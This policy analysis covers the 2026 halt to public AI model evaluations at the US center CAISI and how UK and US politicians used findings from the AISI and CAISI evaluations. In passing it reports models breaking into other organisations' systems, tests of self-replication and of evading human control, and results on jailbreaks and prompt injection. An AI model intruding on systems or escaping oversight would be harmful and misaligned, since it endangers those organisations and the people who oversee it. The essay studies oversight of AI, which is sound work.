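In June 2026, reporters wrote that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The public knows about the instruction only through anonymous sources. CAISI published two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models, and appears to have published none since.

### The sequence of events

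| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves as CAISI's director within days, and Chris Fall replaces him | Press accounts |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official text |
| 9 June | Reports emerge that officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | Official document |
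| 20 July | News breaks that Fall has resigned, and Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Commerce Department spokesperson |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 | Official document |
| August | The White House finalises a testing framework but does not release it | Press account |
| Late September | Trump tells agencies to write "super intelligence", and CAISI becomes CAISSI soon afterwards | Official order and press accounts |
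| 12 October | A report describes a plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the center's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

The leadership changes began before the halt. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Fall resigned after three months. Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* reports that a Commerce Department official indicated both sides had always understood his appointment as temporary. The administration gave no reason for his departure, so his resignation is weak evidence that he was protesting the halt. Raman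 also runs NIST, the center's parent body, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

The new name probably made little practical difference. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the September order applies "super intelligence" to the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that researchers normally use the term only for AI that surpasses people at every mental task. CAISSI's name could therefore mislead readers about the models it tests.

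### What the June order changed

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the June order. The order's section on testing covers only cyber capabilities. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can perform advanced cyber tasks. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber security agency, CISA).

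The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a smaller role. The three lead departments had to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, when they designed the tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", and the order does not list Commerce among those the director should consult.

The order asks developers mainly for access to their models. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as "covered". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners. The order sets no minimum time for testing. It also states that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance for AI models.

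The order does not mention CAISI or tell any agency to stop publishing evaluations. It allows the lead departments to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not specify whether the public could see a summary. It also imposes confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access to covered models. These could prevent officials from publishing results for an American model submitted through the framework. They would not apply to a Chinese model whose weights CAISI had downloaded, or explain a halt to tests of mathematics or biology.

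The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI either. It justifies the order by the need to protect American intellectual property and critical systems from adversaries. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI the job of leading unclassified evaluations, and that work could in principle have continued alongside the new classified tests.

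The framework might clarify who does what, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CNA reported in October that the center has a role in the framework, without describing that role.

### What reporters learned about the instruction

The main account of the halt is a Wall Street Journal report, which appears in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, covered the same report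 on 10 June in Taipei, when it was still 9 June in Washington. Hsiao's article helps date the report but does not independently confirm it.

The White House finalised the framework in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing. If the halt was only meant to last until the government had implemented the order, it should have been close to ending in August. Implementation may have taken longer than the order's deadlines suggest, or the halt may have had another purpose.

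One possible reason is a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluations, and the Hindustan Times describes the order as a win for them. Some officials resented Cairncross' growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said many agencies were contributing and the entire administration was working closely together.

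CAISI also had to remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same unnamed sources. The announcement contained no test results, so the danger of revealing a model's weaknesses doesn't explain its removal well. Officials may have wanted to settle the terms of the order before CAISI advertised its own agreements. That would be consistent with a dispute about control but wouldn't prove there was one.

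### What the center has published since June

The July assessments show that the halt was not complete. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results nine days later, more than a month after the reported instruction. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and the center updated it on 12 August. It appears to be the center's last published model evaluation. The center's website under its new name, CAISSI, lists the GLM-5.2 assessment in its news but not the Kimi K3 one, so it is not a reliable way to check for newer work.

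Both assessments were of Chinese models, but they also included results for American ones. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 gives Claude Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI report that the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack The Last Ones. Officials therefore seem not to have considered every public score for an advanced American model too dangerous.

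The administration may have made an exception for evaluations of Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had called for. The instruction may have been narrower than the reports suggested, or officials may have relaxed it briefly. The available accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

The halt also had a limited effect, because most of the center's evaluations were already private and those it had published since September 2025 all focused on Chinese models. The public therefore mainly lost a source of comparisons between American and Chinese models.

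The center continued other work, publishing material on AI incident practices on 16 October, a chemistry benchmark with the company Scale AI on 28 October and draft guidance on uplift studies on 24 November. These publications can help others run better tests. The guidance on uplift studies, for example, could encourage researchers to include comparison groups and enough participants, which some past studies have lacked. But the public can't learn the results of the government's own evaluations from advice on how to test models.

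The center has published no known model evaluation since July, but some descriptions of the halt are too broad. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", although the center had published the chemistry benchmark 11 days earlier. Representative Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that results "are no longer being published", then cited the July evaluation of Kimi K3.

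### The security case for secrecy

A detailed evaluation can help an attacker choose which model to use. If a report showed that one model was good at breaking into browsers but poor at attacking industrial equipment, while another had the opposite strengths, a criminal could pick the right model without testing both. A result that identified a working jailbreak would be even more dangerous, at least until the developer fixed it.

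Foreign governments could also use a series of scores to see how quickly American models were improving and which abilities still lagged, and so where their own developers might catch up. If the tests drew on secret knowledge about weapons or computer networks, even the wording of a question might reveal what American intelligence agencies knew.

Secrecy can also make the tests more accurate. It keeps the questions out of developers' training data, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold for a "covered" model can't aim to stay just below it. These are good reasons to keep the questions and perhaps the threshold private, but weaker reasons to withhold a score after testing, because an overall percentage reveals little about the questions.

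The security case for withholding evaluations is strongest for detailed methods and unfixed weaknesses, and much weaker for the kinds of results CAISI published in July. An attacker could learn from the GLM-5.2 report that the model never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on software, but anyone could discover this by downloading the model and trying it.

The UK's experience also counts against withholding all results. AISI kept publishing after June, including named results for GPT-6 Astra in September and December, while keeping its most dangerous methods private. It could report that a model was able to carry out an attack without publishing instructions for one. It still had to consider American security interests, because the White House had reportedly pressed American companies to keep new models from AISI.

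### The case for publishing

Public evaluations let outsiders check developers' claims and see results that developers don't publish. Z.ai published its own coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for the cyber, agent-security or safeguard benchmarks that CAISI reported. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models it tested. But it also found that none of 31 publicly known attacks tricked GLM-5.2 into following malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. A customer could use both findings when choosing a model.

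American developers publish more about safety in their system cards, but they choose what to test and report. They can also hire outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that they can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questioned what role government testing would play if companies relied mainly on their own teams and hired evaluators. The government could play a useful role by publishing its own results.

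Publication also lets outsiders check the government's work. Readers could notice the mismatch between the two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 only because both July documents were public. Mistakes in a classified assessment might go unnoticed unless someone else with access repeated the work. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the June order lets the NSA director set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation.

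These checks matter because officials can act on evidence the public hasn't seen. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The center's known publications include no evaluation of Fable 5, one of the models involved, so readers can't use them to judge whether the restrictions were justified or whether Anthropic had fixed the problem.

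Defenders lose information too. Officials could use a classified result to warn federal agencies and selected companies, but a small hospital or software firm outside that group would have to rely on developers, private testers or the British government.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter also overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The classified tests in the June order, for example, cover only cyber capabilities. Secrecy about an exploit may be reasonable, but there is much less reason to hide how often an agent makes a costly mistake when booking a flight.

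### Ways to publish part of the results

The government could delay publication instead of abandoning it. It could withhold a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it, and publish scores for general abilities after a fixed period. At AISI's latest estimate of the pace of progress, a cyber time horizon published three months late would be too low by a factor of about 1.6. That might be acceptable for legislators studying a trend, but less so for a company deciding how urgently to strengthen its network.

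Having a fixed deadline for publication would matter more than exactly how much time it allowed. If officials had to approve each release, they could keep postponing an embarrassing result, whereas if publication were automatic unless they gave a written reason, Congress could at least ask about each exception. The reported June halt had no public end date, so outsiders couldn't tell when publication was overdue.

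The center could also leave the models' names out of its combined charts, as AISI did in its trend report. Readers could probably still identify some points from their release dates, because few American companies build frontier models. Showing only the best score in each quarter would hide the models' identities better and still show the pace of progress, but neither kind of chart would help anyone choose the safer product.

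Classified annexes would keep more information public. The main report could name the model, describe the types of test and give the model's scores, while the annex could contain dangerous questions, successful attack methods and details of unfixed weaknesses. CAISI came close to this approach in its GLM-5.2 report, which gave results from some private tests without releasing the tests.

Officials would still decide what goes in a classified annex, so someone outside the testing agency would need to read it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified standards. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, but the extra review would take time. They already work for some of the agencies whose judgements they would check, so they would be better placed to catch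 technical errors than to resist political pressure.

For most evaluations, the best compromise would be to publish scores after a short, fixed delay and put the dangerous details in an annex. Charts that combine results from several models are a useful fallback when even a model's name is sensitive. Complete secrecy is easiest to defend for a newly discovered weakness, but that justification ends once someone fixes it.

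### Should the center report to the White House?

In October CNA relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. If that is true, Cairncross already had some authority over CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

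The Associated Press's November account is less specific. Two former government officials said that people at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, but the article doesn't confirm that the three officials had moved. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political officials could alter the center's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. The reported halt gives them grounds for concern, because Cairncross would supervise some of the people whose publications he had helped stop. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the results remained private.

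Supporters of closer ties argue that such ties could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Being part of the Commerce Department had not guaranteed it much influence. According to the Hindustan Times, a national security memo published in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. NDTV reports that CAISI was also missing from Gold Eagle, a White House program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce showed why the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions.

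If the center had more influence, officials might act on its test results sooner, but it would not necessarily resume publishing them. There is no White House promise of more money in any of these accounts, and the center's $10 million a year would remain a serious limit even if its leaders had more access to presidential advisers. OpenAI has called for the center to receive more resources and responsibilities, but the company has an interest in who tests its models, and may prefer a civilian body it knows to security agencies that could delay a launch.

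Leaving the center entirely under Commerce would not protect its independence either, because the White House removed one director and reportedly stopped publications while the center was still there. AISI also lacks formal independence from ministers but continued to publish. A public duty to release results, with narrow exceptions for security, would therefore do more for openness than returning the center to its old reporting line.

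The White House could still change these arrangements. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, whose work includes cyber security, biosecurity and standards. TechRadar reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations, which would put the deadline in early 2027.

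## How ministers and legislators used the findings

No minister or legislature is known to have cited a finding from the AI Security Institute (AISI) trend report as the reason for a decision. The closest case came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to MPs from an AISI letter on the day he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. In the year after the report's release, British ministers often praised the institute, and politicians in both countries occasionally cited a government test.

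### Four kinds of use

The weakest use is promotion, in which a minister publicises a report because the government is proud of it. Citing a particular result to support a point is a stronger use. Legislators can also question officials about a result, which creates pressure to respond. The strongest public evidence of use is a decision that records the finding as a reason. An example would be an order to check hospitals' computer systems because AISI had measured a sharp rise in models' hacking skills.

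Naming an institute doesn't count as using its findings. A minister who tells Parliament that Britain has AISI is saying that the government can test models, not what it learned from the tests. Many of the references in Parliament were like this.

### Why a citation doesn't prove influence

Politicians can choose a policy first and look for supporting evidence afterwards, so a citation is weaker evidence of influence the more often they would have made it anyway. If ministers mentioned AISI in 90% of their AI announcements, both when its findings had changed the policy and when they hadn't, a mention would be no evidence of influence.

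A recorded reason for a decision is more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that official explanations name a finding for 50% of the decisions it changed and 5% of the decisions it did not. A mention would then multiply the odds that the finding changed a decision by ten (50 / 5). The absence of a mention would only cut those odds by about half (50 / 95), because explanations would omit the finding for half of the decisions it changed. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the finding had no influence.

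A lack of public references to the findings is weak evidence that ministers did not use them, because officials can brief ministers in private. Before it published the trend report, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with companies. In its press release on the report, the UK government quoted Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Someone with both jobs can pass on a test result in conversation without leaving a record for outsiders to find.

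Ministers might learn AISI's findings before the public does, as the timing of its hardest cyber test shows. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. Its directors wrote to Burnham between those dates, on 29 November. They could have told him that the model had broken into a network AISI had expected to stay secure all year, but there is no public evidence that they did.

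Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. LBC doesn't report who persuaded him, or whether they used any test results.

Ministers may have learned little from the trend report that they couldn't already have heard from AISI. Most members of Parliament didn't have the same access to AISI, so they had more to gain from the report's publication.

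### The promise to inform policy

The UK government's December 2025 factsheet promised to use the trend report "to inform policy decisions". It added that AISI's findings fed into the government's daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. The promise is hard to check because the government didn't name a policy or set a date. The report makes no policy recommendations, so ministers had nothing specific to accept or reject in public.

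The government promoted the report energetically. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it "puts evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI". But its press release made one finding sound broader than it was. It described a roughly 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak "between model generations", although AISI had compared only two systems.

Narayan's answers in Parliament over the following months were more general. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan began his reply by describing his department's responsibility for promoting responsible AI innovation. AISI's trend report can show that a capability is rising, but that won't trigger a decision unless ministers have set the level at which they would act. In November a Commons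 committee still listed the lack of risk thresholds among the critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards.

On 5 March Narayan answered two more questions to which AISI's test results were relevant. Asked whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, he began by saying that AISI "was established to deepen our understanding" of them. Asked how his department defined loss of control, he said that AISI was researching capabilities that might help AI evade human control. Parallel Parliament records both answers. He did not cite the results the trend report had already given on those capabilities, which included success rates above 60% on simplified self-replication tests.

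He gave a similar answer in the House of Commons on 20 May. According to Westminster Brief, he listed "deep capability in Government, with the AI Security Institute" as the first of three ways ministers were making AI development responsible. This argument for having an institute would have worked equally well if AISI had found that progress was slowing.

A government answer in the House of Lords came closer to a commitment. It included the sentence "AI regulated by existing expert regulators will be informed by the AISI findings", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. This is a promise about the future, and the passage doesn't name a regulator or a finding. One way to check whether it is kept is to look for AISI's results in the decisions of bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator.

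### The October measures

On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced a larger set of measures. The government would use frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defences, examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that he also confirmed AISI was evaluating the latest models. Those tests were still in progress, so he had no results from them to cite.

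In the announcement, ministers did give a reason for one decision. Two pilot projects had used AI to help identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, so ministers decided to extend the programme. This evidence came from the pilots, not from AISI's trend data. It was also easier to act on, because officials could see which vulnerabilities the pilots had found and continue the same work, whereas they couldn't use a doubling time to identify which systems needed repair.

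For his other reasons, Narayan mostly cited events. He warned that a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. ITPro also cited, as background to the announcement, the summer's incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

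He said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", a firmer position than in July, when he suggested that legislation could eventually play a part. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the plan gave regulators no new powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration. In October, Britain therefore had very little new AI law that could reflect AISI's findings.

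AISI published its own views on technical best practice the same day, but these were the institute's advice and don't show that ministers had used its tests. The Treasury's promise of extra money that month shows that ministers valued AISI's work, but not that they acted on its evidence.

### Burnham and the AISI letter

Burnham gave AISI its most prominent public role on 30 November, at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees. Liam Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham replied by quoting *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had received from AISI's directors the previous day.

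In the first passage Burnham quoted, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. In the second passage, they concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and again stressed their uncertainty.

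News organisations did not reproduce the letter consistently. In Byrne's transcript of the first passage, AI is speeding up the development of new models. LBC's version has "an accelerating development", which means that the practice of using AI for this is growing faster. Reports also differ on who wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attributes the phrase to AISI, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributes it to Burnham. Someone tracing AISI's influence through the press could easily credit it with a claim it never made.

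Neither passage contains a test score, a time horizon or any other measurement. AISI had insisted that its trend report was not a forecast, but its directors gave the Prime Minister a judgement about where AI was heading "on the current course". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reports. Politicians can use such a judgement more easily than a chart because it connects the evidence to a possible danger, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

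Burnham's own words were stronger than the two passages he read out. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". But he kept the directors' caveat when he quoted them, so MPs heard that AISI was unsure.

### What the letter may have changed

Burnham's office, 10 Downing Street, announced the letter and the new policies together in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham would chair the AI Cabinet committee, offer AISI's expertise to other countries and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Downing Street also attributed Burnham's view of the risk to recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, which is good evidence that AISI affected how he explained his policy.

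It is weaker evidence that the letter caused the policy. Byrne noted in his question that Burnham had already said he would put AI at the centre of his G20 plans. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before AISI's directors sent their letter. The Cabinet committee's stated purpose was to seize the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, which a government might want to do without any warning from AISI. Earlier private briefings from the institute could still have contributed to all these plans.

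The link between evidence and decision was clearer after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles state benefits. The attack forced some services offline on Friday 27 November. By Monday Burnham had ordered an investigation and asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), a Liaison Committee transcript, records the attack as the reason. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

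AISI had been publishing figures on models' hacking skills for almost a year by then, but the review followed an attack on a department rather than a test result. This doesn't prove that the tests had no effect. Burnham said officials had been prepared for such an attack and had rehearsed their response, and AISI's warnings may have been one reason for this.

The NCSC responded more directly to AISI's tests. In December, it advised organisations to stop relying on older cyber-risk analyses. This advice closely fits the Zero Energy results, which showed that models had improved faster than AISI expected. But the NCSC is a technical agency that had helped review the test, so it needed much less persuading than a minister with no background in the subject.

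### Citations in Parliament

On 8 January 2026, three weeks after AISI published its trend report, the House of Lords held a short debate on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax of Cameron's question for the debate cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Part of AISI's report covered the same danger. Fairfax may have cited MI5 instead because he wrote his question before the report came out, or because he thought a warning from MI5 would carry more weight with his colleagues than laboratory tests.

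MPs asked about AISI's access to models more often than about its results. Ministers could answer the questions about access without discussing how quickly AI was improving or what the government should do about it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, set a deadline of 5 September 2025 for written submissions, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. AISI published the trend report more than three months later. The committee held further hearings in January and February 2026. Its witnesses included Google, Meta, Microsoft, three regulators and Narayan, but nobody appeared for AISI.

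When the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September, it used AISI mainly as an example of a gap in the law. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee pointed out that developers dealt with AISI voluntarily and that AISI had no statutory power. It called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It also proposed prohibitions that covered the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

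Evidence about the pace of progress would have been relevant to that proposal. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* instead links the committee's concern about AI escaping human control to OpenAI's security incident in July. An incident is persuasive because it has already happened, while AISI warns that its tests simplify real conditions. But a single incident can't show whether the danger is growing, which repeated tests are meant to do.

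Committees have one advantage over AISI, because the government is expected to answer their reports. AISI's trend report came with no deadline for a reply. The reply to this committee report was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* states that the deadline passed with no commitments from the government.

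### The Commons committee's proposed law

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal in its November report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but concluded that its work depended on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It wanted a separate regulator that could pause risky training, block a model's release or suspend a service.

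Under this plan, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable and the regulator would enforce the limits. Outsiders would probably find it easier to trace how AISI's findings were used, because the regulator would have to justify blocking a product. At present, ministers can take no action on a finding without explaining why.

Byrne wrote that a report on AI safety published a fortnight before Burnham's hearing had "set out many of the principles" that the Prime Minister then adopted. He called it "our Report", which appears to mean *Guardrails for Growth*. Both the committee and Burnham wanted independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. But the committee wanted to give a British regulator legal powers, while Burnham emphasised international agreement and asked companies to be transparent. Byrne has an interest in claiming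 that the Prime Minister followed his advice.

Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, separately introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill defines such AI by whether it could seriously damage Britain's security. Officials would need tests like AISI's to apply that definition. But the bill lacked government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

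### Senator Budd's letter

Members of the US Congress cited the government's evaluations while arguing that it should keep publishing them. On 26 June 2026, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (Budd, 2026). He had read reports that officials had told the US center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its findings.

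Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its mission alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He called the National Security Agency's expertise critical for dealing with the security risks of leading models, and did not object to classified cyber tests. But he complained that researchers and businesses would lose useful information if CAISI could no longer publish.

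Budd's letter cites two CAISI evaluations. He used the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to show that the center publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones. He used the September 2025 evaluation to argue that CAISI's work on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He gave no scores and did not ask for restrictions on DeepSeek, and his argument relied more on CAISI having published the comparisons than on its exact findings.

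Senator Ted Budd also sent copies of his letter to the officials best placed to change the policy, including the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the director of the National Security Agency and the White House chief of staff. Four days later, his office made the letter public in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The release called on CAISI to "resume" publishing, which was blunter than Budd's own wording.

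Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios is known to have replied publicly. CAISI published its two July assessments of Chinese models, the kind of evaluation Budd had praised, within a month of his letter. The letter could have helped, but President Trump's AI Action Plan had already called for such evaluations. CAISI then appears to have stopped publishing evaluations again, so any effect was brief.

### Other uses in Congress

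The Associated Press, in its November article on the US center, dates questions from Congress to August, probably referring to a letter that Representative Ro Khanna sent to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Budd had raised the halt about seven weeks earlier, so congressional concern began before August. His letter is consistent with the AP's date because it was addressed to the White House and contained requests but no questions.

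Khanna, a Democrat from California, cited the evaluation of Kimi K3 while complaining that CAISI's results were no longer being published. Budd and Khanna came from different parties but used the evaluations for much the same purpose. Neither letter is evidence that a finding changed a law or a budget.

In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives formed a group to work on AI safety. Seven were Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The founders said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and similar incidents involving Anthropic had shown why Congress needed to understand the risks better. They planned to invite developers, independent experts and government officials to brief the group. If the US center's staff take part, private briefings could become more important than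 published evaluations in informing Congress, and outsiders could find them harder to follow.

### Documented uses

The table covers ministers' statements and parliamentary answers, Burnham's evidence to MPs, published accounts of two committee reports, and letters and announcements from members of Congress. It does not cover Burnham's UN speech of 22 September 2026, the government's AI update of 7 September or its cyber policy papers. It is also not based on a complete search of Hansard, the official record of Parliament, or of congressional hearings and bills. If any of those sources recorded the trend report as a reason for a decision, the conclusion that no known decision rests on it would be wrong.

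| Date | Person or body | Finding or evidence cited | Action | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | UK government | The trend report's main results | Publicised the report | Promotion only |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax | MI5's warning about autonomous AI | Opened a Lords debate | No AISI finding in his question |
| January to May 2026 | Narayan | AISI's work in general | Answered questions from MPs | Named the institute |
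| 26 June 2026 | Budd | Two CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek models | Asked the White House to allow publication | Citation, with no proven effect |
| 13 August 2026 | Khanna | The Kimi K3 evaluation | Complained to the Commerce Department | Citation, with no proven effect |
| 14 September 2026 | Joint Committee on Human Rights | AISI's lack of legal powers | Recommended an AI bill | Named the institute |
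| 12 October 2026 | Narayan | Results of two government cyber pilots | Extended the use of AI in cyber defence | Recorded reason, but not an AISI finding |
| November 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI's expertise and reliance on cooperation | Recommended a law and a regulator | Named the institute |
| 19 November 2026 | House AI safety caucus | Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Formed a cross-party group | No government test in its stated reasons |
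| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | AISI's judgement that AI could outpace human control | Announced a Cabinet committee and a G20 plan | Citation alongside a decision |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | Ordered a review of cyber defences | Recorded reason, but not an AISI finding |
| December 2026 | NCSC | AISI's Zero Energy results | Advised against relying on older risk analyses | Probable influence on official advice |
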